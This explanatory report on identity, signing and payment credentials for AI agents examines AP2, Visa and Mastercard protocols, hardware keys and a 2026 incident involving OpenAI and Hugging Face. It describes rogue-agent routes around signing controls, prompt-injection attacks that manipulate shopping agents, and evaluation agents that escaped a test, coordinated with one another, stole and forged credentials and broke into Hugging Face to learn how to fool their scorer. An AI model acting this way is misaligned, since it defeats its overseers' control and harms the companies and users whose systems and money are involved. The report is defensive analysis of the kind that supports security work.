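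Part of the highest level already exists. World, the identity project of Tools for Humanity, has released a test version of AgentKit, which lets someone who has proved they are human with an iris scan delegate that proof to an agent. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reports World's example of why this might be useful, which is that a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens on Moltbook, a social network for agents. One person can delegate to several agents, but sites can recognise that they all belong to the same person, according to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*. The ticket shop could therefore sell four tickets per person, however many agents each person sent. The credential shows that a person delegated to the agent at some point,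 not that the person is still watching it, so an agent that later went astray could still present it.

### When an agent copies itself

Suppose an agent keeps its signing key in a file and copies all its files to a second server. Both copies can now sign, and a shop sees the same name and key from each. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure that an agent instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

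1Password, a password-manager company, has published a design in which a separate program on the user's device keeps the signing key in a secure store, such as the Secure Enclave on an Apple computer, and the key never leaves it. The agent holds no long-lived key, so a copy of the agent on another machine can't sign for itself. The copy might still get signatures if the original agent stayed on the device and relayed its requests, unless the program guarding the key detected this. The strength of the credential also depends on how the device is enrolled. A company can vouch for a device it manages, but on a personal device the design relies on the user's own login, and the server grants narrower permissions.

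When a provider signs an agent's requests, the key stays on the provider's machines. If someone copied the model behind ChatGPT's agent to a rented server, the copy could write the same requests as the original, but they would reach websites unsigned. An escaped agent would therefore lose the ability to send signed requests, unless it logged in to the provider with a stolen password or its own account and had the provider's browser send them.

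Otsuka and colleagues explain that a platform which attests workloads can identify thousands of running instances of the same agent without enrolling each one separately. An agent with permission to start new programs might therefore obtain valid credentials for every copy it made. The copies would at least have separate identities in the platform's log, so an investigator could see which one did what.

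Permissions can multiply even when somebody approves every copy of an agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider an agent that may spend 100 units of money. It produces two modified versions of itself. Each passes a check that it stays within the original's limits and receives the original's budget, so together they can spend 200. If one version may read private data and the other may contact outside addresses, they can also work together to send the data out, even though nobody approved that.

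Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger, outside the agents' control, that divides authority when an agent splits. If the parent had a budget *B* and has spent *s* of it, its two successors receive budgets *b*₁ and *b*₂ such that

*b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ *B* − *s*

A parent agent that has spent 30 of its 100 units can therefore pass on the remaining 70, perhaps as 40 to one successor and 30 to another. The ledger retires the parent and activates both successors in a single step, so that a crash can't leave all three able to spend. If the owner goes back to an older version of the agent, the ledger treats it as a new generation and doesn't restore money already spent. When the owner revokes an ancestor's authority, its descendants lose any authority they derived from it. A descendant that was offline at the time finds this out when it next tries to act.

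The prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test runs and passed 16 crash simulations. These tests show that the rules work on cases the researchers chose. The researchers' proof assumes that every protected action passes through a gatekeeper that consults the ledger, and that every descendant is on record. The prototype doesn't check that a caller holds a key.

A rogue copy of an agent has no reason to record itself in the ledger. If it used its parent's credential, the ledger should still stop the two at a combined 100 units, because they would share one budget, but it would record their spending as one agent's. The ledger would not protect a website that never consulted it. The scheme therefore suits a company that controls every route by which its agents spend money or send data, but is much less useful to a shop that receives a request from an agent it has never seen.

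### Paying customers, open models and agents on the inside

The easiest way for a rogue agent to get a provider's signature may be to pay for it. An agent on a rented server could open an account with a cloud-browser company and control the browser remotely. An online boot shop, for example, would then receive requests with the company's valid signature. The company would see a payment, some account details and a series of page visits, but not the model choosing the pages, which would run elsewhere. Whether the company noticed anything would depend on how it checks its customers and how closely it watches their traffic.

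A rogue agent that used ChatGPT's agent in the same way would expose more of itself to OpenAI, which runs both the model and the browser. OpenAI could examine the instructions as well as the visits and refuse some of them. A website still couldn't see the instructions. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as an "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. Sites can at least learn from this that an agent with a valid OpenAI signature may be following a stranger's instructions.

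An agent running on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, may have no provider that could sign for it or switch it off. It can publish its own key, rent a browser that signs its requests, or send them unsigned. A site could insist on a credential from a recognised AI company, but that would shut out honest people who run open models on their own computers, and the rogue agent could still rent a browser that signs.

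*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a credential that doesn't have to come from an AI company. Each agent creates its own identifier and attaches a fingerprint of its model, a record of its measured behaviour and a delegation from a human who answers for it. Everyone who downloads the same open model has the same fingerprint. The design doesn't use trusted hardware to confirm that the fingerprinted model is the one running, so verifiers have to detect a swapped model from changes in its behaviour. A model that had behaved badly from the start would show no change. The researchers assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. The human delegation would be harder to get, because it requires either a person willing to be held responsible or somebody else's identity.

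An agent inside the issuer's own systems may not need an account or a copy of the key. This is plausible, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped an internal security evaluation, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). If an escaped agent could reach its company's signing service, it could request a signature, and websites would see an ordinary request from a well-known provider. The company could make this harder by testing agents on a network with no route to the signing service, and by signing only requests that belong to a customer's open session. It could also record every signature in a log that its agents can't alter, so that if a bank complained about a signed request, the company could check whether it came from a customer's session.

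## Payment-network credentials for agents that shop

A card purchase passes through businesses that already have contracts with one another, and the bank that issued the card can decline it. Card networks can therefore do more about a misbehaving agent than a website that checks a signature can. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, and Mastercard's Agent Pay both identify the agent to the shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead records what the customer agreed to buy and pay.

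### One purchase through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Suppose Brightcart wants its agent to buy boots for customers who hold Visa cards. Brightcart registers with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in its own directory. The shop looks up the key there rather than at an address supplied by the sender, so a newly created key fails the check unless Visa has accepted it.

The directory is therefore only as reliable as Visa's enrolment process. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the listed agents as "Visa-approved" but doesn't set out what an applicant must show. A check of company papers would keep out a newly escaped agent with no company, but it would do less to stop a criminal willing to register one.

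When the agent reaches the boot shop, it can send three kinds of information, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*: whether it has come to look up products or to buy, whether Ms Okafor already has an account there, and payment data.

The agent signs its request in the Web Bot Auth format and adds a tag: `agent-browser-auth` for browsing or `agent-payer-auth` for paying. The tag only states what the agent intends to do, but the shop can enforce it by refusing a browsing tag at the checkout. According to Lohe and Allen, Cloudflare checks the request on the shop's behalf. It checks the signature and timestamps as it would for any Web Bot Auth request, but takes the key from the payment network's directory. It also confirms that the protocol allows the tag and that the nonce hasn't been used recently. The protocol requires a nonce, while Web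 Bot Auth makes it optional.

Visa writes that these checks establish that a request is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source", but "unaltered" applies only to the parts that the agent signed. In Lohe and Allen's sample browsing request, the signature lasts an hour and covers the site and the page. That would not be enough for a payment, because the signature would not cover the price or delivery address. Visa's protocol has further signatures for the customer's details and the payment data.

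The shop then tells the agent how to pay. The agent might hand over a payment token, fill in the guest checkout form as a person would, or pay a very small fee like those some sites charge per page. If it pays by card, Ms Okafor's bank still approves or declines the charge.

Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. The rule would spare honest agents from puzzle tests, but it would also spare a rogue agent that got hold of a listed key. Lohe and Allen also publish a sketch of an agent's signing code. The code signs a request to whatever address its caller names, without checking who the caller is. They offer it only to illustrate the steps, but a developer who put it online unchanged would be signing requests for strangers.

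### Mastercard Agent Pay, and tokens with limits

Lohe and Allen describe Mastercard's Agent Pay as working in much the same way, with the same signature format, a compulsory nonce and separate tags for browsing and paying. However, Mastercard keeps its own directory, so Brightcart has to register with both networks. An operator that Visa expelled could stay on Mastercard's list unless the networks exchanged notices. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth.

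Mastercard also has a system, Verifiable Intent, that produces a proof of what the customer authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, point out that this proof helps settle a dispute after the purchase but doesn't prevent the purchase.

In both schemes the agent may pay with a token, a substitute for the card number. The shop charges the token, and the card network looks up the card behind it. Because the shop never sees the real number, a thief who copies the shop's records gets only the token. The token's issuer can also attach conditions. Ms Okafor's token might work only at the boot shop, for up to £60, until Friday. If a thief tried to use it at an electronics shop, the network would decline the charge.

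Someone has to be able to check each condition. The network sees the merchant and the amount of every charge, so it can enforce those limits itself. To limit a token to one agent, it also needs proof of which agent is presenting it, such as a signature made with that agent's key. Without such proof, naming an agent on the token doesn't stop another agent from using it. Louck and colleagues designed a stricter token for AP2. A wallet issues it for one logged-in session and one exact cart, and only the named merchant can redeem it, once.

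### What the customer signs under AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. AP2 relies on signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate goes to the shop and states what the customer is buying. A payment mandate goes to the customer's wallet provider, the shop's payment processor and, where there is one, the card network. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use mandates in a related shopping standard, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

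AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two ways to buy. If Ms Okafor is present, her agent fills a cart and the shop signs the result: one pair of boots, size 42, £140, to 12 Mill Lane. Software computes a digest of that signed checkout and puts it into both mandates:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed checkout)

A screen then shows Ms Okafor the details and asks for her approval. Ordinary code has to run this screen, because a language model could misreport the cart. Once she approves, nobody can move her payment to another cart without detection. If the shop raised the price to £160, the digest would no longer match her mandates.

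If Ms Okafor won't be there, she approves limits in advance. These "open" mandates also contain her agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds suitable boots, it signs the final mandates itself, and the shop and wallet provider check them against the limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines these limits, among others:

| Limit | What the verifier checks | In the boots order |
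|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | the payee is on the list | the agent can't pay another shop |
| Amount range | the payment lies between the minimum and maximum | a £60 maximum rules out the £140 boots |
| Payment instruments | the card or account is on the list | the agent can't switch to her savings account |
| Execution date | the payment falls within the dates | the permission ends on Friday |
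| Reference | the payment belongs to one particular open checkout mandate | money for boots can't pay for a different errand |
| Budget | repeated payments stay within a total | a monthly allowance holds |

For the budget, the verifier needs a running total. If the agent has already made payments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, it may make a further payment *a* only if

*a* + (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ) ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget. With a £100 allowance and £70 spent, a £25 pair of laces and polish goes through and a £35 one doesn't.

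A rogue agent could use permission for a single purchase to buy twice. Suppose Ms Okafor allows one payment of up to £60, and the agent signs for a £55 pair at each of two shops. Each order is within the limit. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to sign a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, but a rogue agent has no reason to obey. AP2 allows the wallet provider, the network and the payment processor to reject the second order but does not require them to. She is protected only if one of them keeps a record of the first order and checks the second against it.

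### What a shop or bank can prove afterwards

Suppose Ms Okafor tells her bank that she never ordered the £140 boots. The shop can produce the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the wallet provider can produce the payment mandate. An investigator recomputes the digest from the shop's signed checkout, confirms that both mandates contain it and checks that the receipts refer to those mandates. If everything matches, the records show which goods, price, payee and card somebody approved. A Web Bot Auth signature would show only that the request came from Brightcart.

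AP2 accepts a mandate signed with either the user's own credential or that of an agent provider the verifier trusts, so the signer may not be the user. In the documentation's worked example, the key on the open payment mandate is named `agent-provider-key-1`. If Brightcart signs as the agent provider, the record shows that Brightcart vouched for Ms Okafor's approval. If she claims that Brightcart made the approval up, or that someone else was logged in as her, the signature can't show whether she is right.

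The mandates also can't show that the agent chose well. If Ms Okafor's limits didn't mention her size, the evidence would favour the shop even if the boots didn't fit.

AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss. Under its original specification, shops were expected to submit mandates as evidence when contesting a disputed card payment under the card networks' rules. Version 0.2 likewise leaves dispute handling and evidence storage out of scope.

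### Using one mandate twice

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) examines what happens to a valid mandate after it is signed in the first version of AP2. Agents often retry a request when a reply is slow, run several tasks at once and write details to logs. An honest agent might therefore submit the same mandate twice by accident, or a thief with access to the logs might resubmit it.

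The researchers built a simulated payment service and sent it three kinds of misuse: a repeated mandate, a mandate reused for another task or merchant, and a mandate redirected before it reached its intended destination. A verifier that checked only the signature and expiry date stopped none of them. They then added two checks. One accepts each mandate's random number only once. The other compares the request with a digest of its intended context:

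H(task, agent, merchant, scope)

| Checks made besides signature and expiry | Same mandate repeated | Mandate used in another context |
|---|---|---|
| none | accepted | accepted |
| single-use number | rejected | accepted |
| context | accepted | rejected |
| both | rejected | rejected |

The single-use number doesn't protect a diverted mandate because the thief may be the first to use it. With both checks, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

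These rates of 0% and 100% follow from the design, because a verifier can detect every repeat if it stores every number and none if it stores nothing. The experiment therefore can't measure how often anyone reuses a mandate in practice. It does show that the checks add little overhead and that a service needs both. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay. Lan and colleagues note that their verifier would still accept a purchase by a manipulated agent, because the mandate would be valid and used in its proper context.

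### Changing what the agent decides to buy

A dishonest merchant can influence a purchase before anyone signs anything, because the agent reads the merchant's product descriptions. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it never put an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

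In another test, a malicious user asked the agent for other customers' details. The agent exposed another account's data in two of ten trials and partly tried to in three more. Ten trials of a single shopping request are too few to give a reliable rate, and the ranking test measured the agent's recommendations, not signed purchases.

Louck and colleagues traced some of the attacks through to the signed cart. They ran the unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2 with a malicious merchant and an honest user, and tried three kinds of attack.

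| Merchant's text | What went wrong | Success |
|---|---|---|
| tells the agent to look up another person's payment methods | the wallet returned a stranger's card description | 90% of 50 scenarios |
| tells the agent to change the cart | an extra item, a different price or a wrong total reached the signed cart | 56% of 50 scenarios |
| claims that the cheaper product is discontinued, for example | the agent chose the dearer product | 73.3% of 90 scenarios |

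The researchers reworded the instructions until they worked well, so these rates are for a persistent attacker. Their first wording of the card lookup succeeded in 32% of cases and the third in 90%. The first two rows are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the samples' default model, and the last row is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Mandates can't prevent the card lookup, because it happens before there is a cart to sign. A much simpler fix is for the wallet to refuse to look up anyone other than the person logged in. The team reported the flaw, and the vendor accepted it as a bug of moderate severity.

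The false claim about stock is harder to deal with because it contains no instruction that a filter could spot, and the resulting cart holds a real product at its advertised price. Louck and colleagues ran strict checks comparing 68 carts produced by the attack with the shop's listings, and all 68 passed. The attack succeeded in between 23.3% and 73.3% of scenarios across 17 Google models and in 41.1% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but in only 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check with the merchant or suggest something else. A shop or bank can't tell from a signed mandate which model chose the goods.

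The same sentence also worked on Google's consumer assistant. When the researchers pasted it into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When they put it on a web page for the assistant to read, the strongest wordings led the assistant to recommend the more expensive product in all 12 trials. The page never did this without the sentence. These were only recommendations, not purchases, but an agent authorized to buy would read the same kind of page.

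Payment limits contain some of the damage. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the customer present sets no limits, while its sample for absent customers sets a list of payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues took manipulated transactions from tests of 27 models and then ran AP2's own limit checks on them. The payee list rejected all 634 payments redirected to the attacker. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices but let through all 597 unwanted add-ons, because they hadn't raised the total.

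AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the limits to cap the loss. If Ms Okafor sets a £60 maximum at one shop, a dishonest description can cost her £60 and get her the wrong boots. A limit of £1,000 at any shop would protect her much less. When she is present, she is also protected because she sees the cart before signing. The experiments didn't measure how many shoppers would notice a more expensive product or an extra item.

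Louck and colleagues suggest asking the customer for approval whenever the agent picks a more expensive product than necessary and the customer hasn't set a budget. In their tests, this flagged all 68 manipulated choices. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases without a stated budget, but none of the eight with one. Shoppers who are asked every time they buy a premium product may soon approve without reading the question.

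Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk. In one arrangement, a marketplace presents itself as a single merchant while hidden sellers supply the goods. Ms Okafor's mandate could correctly name the marketplace without identifying who would send the boots. The researchers demonstrated the high-risk threats on their own system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. For the same reason, none of these studies can measure how much money real shoppers lose to such attacks.

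### Stolen cards in phone wallets

Phone wallets are the closest precedent for what happens when enrolment fails even though the cryptography works. After Apple Pay launched in 2014, criminals added stolen card details to their own iPhones. Apple Pay gave each phone a token in place of the card number and required a fingerprint before each payment, and both protections worked. The weak point was enrolment, when the bank had to decide whether the person adding the card was its owner. Some banks accepted as proof personal details that thieves could buy along with the card number. The thief then had a valid token for somebody else's account and could approve payments with his own fingerprint.

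Banks responded with stricter checks, such as sending a one-time code to the cardholder or requiring a login to the banking app. Criminals then tricked cardholders into giving them the codes, which they used to load cards into Apple's and Google's wallets.

The same could happen with shopping agents. If a criminal linked Ms Okafor's stolen card to his own agent, he could approve the cart himself and get a valid mandate. The shop would have strong evidence that a registered agent bought the boots with the approval of whoever enrolled the card. Under AP2, connecting an agent to a wallet provider "may require" the user to log in with that provider. The strength of that login matters more here than the signature on any later purchase.

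### What a bank adds, and payments without an agent credential

Payment credentials have clear advantages over signed web requests. A website that admits Brightcart's agent has to judge the agent's behaviour from the pages it visits, whereas a payment mandate can cap the loss in pounds before the agent starts. A party outside the agent enforces the cap, so the agent can't decide to raise it.

The bank can decline a charge even when every signature is valid. Under AP2, the bank may learn from the payment request that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present. It can compare a £140 order with Ms Okafor's usual spending and ask her to confirm it in her banking app. If the bank blocks her token, she loses the use of one card with one agent, and Brightcart's other customers are unaffected, whereas refusing a shared key would affect all two million people who use it.

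When a payment goes wrong, somebody also loses money and so has a reason to investigate. In a card dispute, the bank or the shop usually bears the loss, depending on the network's rules. A news site, by contrast, may never find out that it admitted a disguised agent.

All of this applies only to agents that use the credentials. An agent can instead enter an ordinary card number at a guest checkout, where it looks to the shop like a human customer. The cardholder may have given the agent the number, or it may be stolen. The bank can still decline the charge or ask for confirmation, but it has no signal that an agent is involved. A shop could prevent this only by refusing all card payments without an agent credential, which would turn away its human customers.

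Paying in cryptocurrency also removes the bank. The x402 protocol, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets software pay directly, and Cloudflare has added it to its tools so that anyone building an agent can use it. The payer needs a funded wallet, which is essentially another key pair, and no card network has to approve the agent first. AP2 can attach mandates to x402 payments, and Visa is working with Coinbase to make their protocols compatible, but sellers can accept payment without a mandate. Issuers of some dollar-backed coins can freeze a wallet, though someone has to identify it first.

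This matters most for an agent that has escaped and needs a server to run on. It would have to find a hosting company that takes cryptocurrency, or use a stolen card, which the bank might decline. If the charge went through, the cardholder might dispute it a week later, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. An agent that breaks into a company's servers with leaked passwords, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, doesn't have to make a payment.

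## Stolen keys in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face began with credentials that strangers had left on the internet, used those to collect better ones, and eventually forged tokens that the systems accepted as genuine. They never registered a key or paid for anything. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, when some of the agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the live servers behind its service. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

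METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left each other messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. An agent that found a working credential could post it on the board for hundreds of others to use.

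Investigators quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. But METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

These agents were close to rogue in the strict sense. OpenAI was accountable for them and could have switched them off, but it did not find evidence that they were involved until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It knew of the break-in by 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected.

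### User tokens left in public

Hugging Face's user tokens are bearer tokens, so the agents could use any they found. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run first used an exposed token on 13 May to look for a file its task required. On 26 May, other agents found six more. They created a repository in one user's name and set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

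On 10 July an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, checked that the accounts could upload material, and posted the tokens on the message board. The day before, agents had found a leaked login for another company's storage service in a public archive of pasted text. They used that account until 13 July to store files and other stolen credentials.

The 14 tokens gave the agents only the access that ordinary users have, but the agents may have needed it. METR reports that agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts that day, and OpenAI told METR it had seen no attempt succeed. The exposed tokens let the agents upload a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose their own secrets.

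Agents looking for such tokens can find many of them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for tools that agents use, of which 2,117 still worked.

### Credentials from inside Hugging Face

The agents took the first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 05:04 working production credentials were on the message board. Over the next two days the agents collected many more, and several of these led to others.

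| Credential | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|
| production credential from a data server | another agent read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset |
| a hijacked server's service token | read a secret for the tool that controls access to Hugging Face's server clusters |
| the secret for that tool | listed about 54 destinations and viewed one cluster's inventory with an administrator's reach |
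| key to the company's private network | connected an outside machine to the network and downloaded source code |
| key to the code repositories | changed a private repository and proposed a change to its code |

The agents also took database passwords, tokens for the staff messaging system and dozens of keys to other companies' services. Someone closed the proposed code change before it reached the live product. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running commands on one server to having administrator access on several clusters.

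Narrow permissions stopped some of the agents' requests. One agent obtained temporary credentials that identified it as a particular server. It could read that server's details, but the system refused its requests for the wider list of servers and for stored secrets. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered failed. These failures did little to set the agents back, because they could immediately try another request.

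SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run commands. It recommends giving credentials narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes. A token with a five-minute lifetime would have expired before it reached the message board, 26 minutes after the first disclosure. But an agent still on the server could have collected each new token. Short lifetimes therefore work best against a thief who has lost access to where the tokens are issued.

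### Signing keys and forged tokens

The credentials described so far all belonged to legitimate holders, and the agents copied them. On 12 July the agents made their own. Many services issue signed tokens that list the holder's identity and permissions. Someone who steals a user's token can act only as that user, but the service's signing key can be used to create tokens for anyone.

The boots order shows why a verifier can't detect this. Changing the delivery address gave the order a digest of 9, which the fraudster couldn't sign without the signing key, 7. If he had stolen the key, he could have computed 9⁷ = 4,782,969, divided by 33 and sent the remainder, 15, as the signature, just as Brightcart's software would have done. The shop would then have computed 15³ = 3,375, divided by 33 and got a remainder of 9, which matches the digest.

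The agents used stolen keys against two organisations. On 12 July, one of them forged a token using signing material from Hugging Face's production systems, then used the token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. It didn't need that user's own token or password.

The second theft was from OpenAI. Its agents fetched software packages through an internal copy of Artifactory, made by the company JFrog. On the morning of 13 July, agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign its tokens and forged a token that named them as an administrator. The token was signed with RSA, the method used in the boots example, and Artifactory accepted it. Half an hour later, the agents were using it to list Artifactory's users and their permissions.

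### A skipped check and a key left behind

On 26 June, an agent had already obtained a valid administrator token from Artifactory without using a stolen key. The agent sent a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, together with a genuine token for renewing access. Artifactory should have refused the forgery, but it returned a new administrator token with a valid signature. The new token would pass any later check because Artifactory had signed it. Another agent then used it to create a lasting user account.

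A longer key or a newer signature method wouldn't have helped, because the cryptographic check had produced the correct result and the software didn't act on it. Similar mistakes are possible with Web Bot Auth. For example, a shop could look up a stored key by its fingerprint alone and credit a fraudster's order to Brightcart. Each verifier has to implement the checks correctly, and agents can test thousands of verifiers to find one that doesn't. OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory offline on 5 July, nine days after the forged token, and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day.

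The other failure concerned the signing key stolen on 13 July. An encrypted copy stayed in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone with access to the service could read without logging in, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model came across these files, decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

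The key still worked after six days, and OpenAI's investigation established the theft only after an alert on 19 July. The agents that stole the key didn't have to keep running or keep hidden access, because the files they left were enough for agents they had never dealt with to use it. The evidence for this episode is thinner than for the attack on Hugging Face, because METR's review stopped at 13 July and Axios relies on OpenAI's account.

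Replacing the key would have stopped further forgeries but left in place anything the agents had already set up. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

### If every key had been in hardware

An agent's signing key can stay in a security chip, which takes in a digest and returns a signature, as in 1Password's design. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, develops the idea further but is still a design, with no full implementation or measurements.

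In Ganesan's scheme, a separate program called the authenticator holds a different key for each agent and each service. The software that launched the agent tells the authenticator which site the agent is connected to, so a hijacked model can't obtain a signature for one site and use it at another. A person approves the agent's limits in advance with a passkey, a hardware-backed login that many phones already have. For actions the person has marked as risky, the authenticator asks for a new approval on the person's device, and that approval covers only one action.

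Each signature also includes a counter that must increase with each use. If someone did copy a key, the copy or the original would eventually send a number no higher than the last one, and the service would revoke the credential.

The table applies the idea to the incident as if every credential had been a single-use signature that covered one complete request and was made with a key stored in a chip.

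| Step in the incident | With keys in hardware |
|---|---|
| using exposed user tokens in May and July | fails, because there is no token to find |
| posting a server's credential for other agents | a copy is useless, but an agent on the server can request signatures for the others |
| moving between clusters from a hijacked server | still works where that server has permission |
| connecting an outside machine to the private network | fails, unless a hijacked server may approve new machines |
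| forging an administrator token on 13 July | still works while the agents control the service that signs tokens |
| reusing the leftover key on 19 July | fails, because the files contain no key |
| getting a valid token for an invalid one on 26 June | still works if the service skips the check |

The measure in the first row might have changed the outcome most. Without exposed tokens, the agents would have needed their own accounts, and as far as OpenAI could tell, they never managed to open one. But they might have kept trying to register. Hundreds of agents were working on the problem, some with budgets for several days, and they had little reason to continue registration attempts once they had 14 working tokens.

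Hardware helps much less once an intruder controls the machine, because the chip signs what the machine's software sends it, whether the request comes from the proper program or from an intruder. Ganesan's authenticator therefore signs only for programs that it launched itself, but it enforces this restriction in software. Ganesan acknowledges that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat it and explicitly leaves such intruders out of scope. At Hugging Face, the agents had full control of at least one production server by the end of 11 July.

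They could also have used the chip remotely. The hijacked Hugging Face servers were already fetching new commands every five seconds and uploading the results. An agent elsewhere could have sent a request through that channel and received it back signed. The counter wouldn't reveal this, because every signature would come from the original chip and the numbers would rise as usual.

Human approval could still block some actions. An agent with control of a server can't produce a signature from an employee's phone, so requiring one for every new administrator account would have been a real obstacle to creating those 22 accounts. But servers exchange requests all day without anyone watching, and nobody could approve each one. Much of what the agents did, such as reading data or fetching stored secrets, resembles that routine traffic.

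Ganesan's own assessment of past thefts is more favourable, partly because the thieves had less control. In one case from 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and used AI tools already installed there to search for more. Ganesan judges that hardware keys would have blocked this, since the packages needed only to read files. No one has tested this judgment about the design.

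Storing the keys in hardware would still have limited the agents' use of them. A copied key works from anywhere until someone replaces it, but an intruder can use a key held in a chip only while it has access to the machine. Once Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised servers, the agents would have lost the use of those keys, though not of any new keys they had registered in the meantime.

### Proving where a key is held

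A website can't tell from a signature whether the key is in a chip or in an ordinary file. Hardware attestation is meant to provide that information. The chip signs a statement about where the key is held or what software the machine is running, and the chip's maker vouches for the key that signed it. Ganesan converts these statements into four levels, so that a site doesn't have to understand each maker's format.

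| Level | Where the key is held |
|---|---|
| 0 | in ordinary software |
| 1 | in the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
| 2 | in a dedicated security chip, with the machine's other software able to run as usual |
| 3 | in a protected part of the processor that also isolates the agent's program, after a check of the software that launched it |

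A site could accept level 1 for reading pages and require level 2 and a person's approval for publishing software.

Even the highest level might not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. This kind of attestation shows that the machine started the expected software. Hugging Face's servers were running the expected software when a malicious dataset exploited flaws in it. A check at startup would have passed, and the protected area would have released its keys to a program that the agents later took over. Attestation works better against someone who replaces the software before it starts, which is the case Ganesan's cloud design addresses.

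Researchers have also broken the hardware. The Foreshadow attack, published in 2018, recovered keys that Intel's processors used to sign attestations, so an attacker could forge attestations for a protected program that wasn't running. TPM-Fail, published in 2019, recovered signing keys from one maker's security chips and from Intel's built-in equivalent by timing their signatures. Both attacks needed only software, and the manufacturers issued fixes. TEE.fail, published in 2025, recovered attestation keys from newer Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and that an attacker attaches to the machine's memory.

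An agent on a rented server can't attach a device to the memory, so it would need a flaw that software can exploit. A person running a rogue agent on their own machine could attach one. With one extracted attestation key, that person could claim level 3 for keys held in ordinary files, and a website couldn't tell until the manufacturer withdrew its approval of the extracted key. Ganesan leaves physical attacks out of scope too, and accepts that the scheme depends on trusting the hardware makers and cloud companies.

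### Test conditions, and the keys that websites rely on

The agents in this incident were unusual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the most the models could do. It had also trained the main model to be highly persistent and given its agents some tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In a test it later designed and ran itself, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

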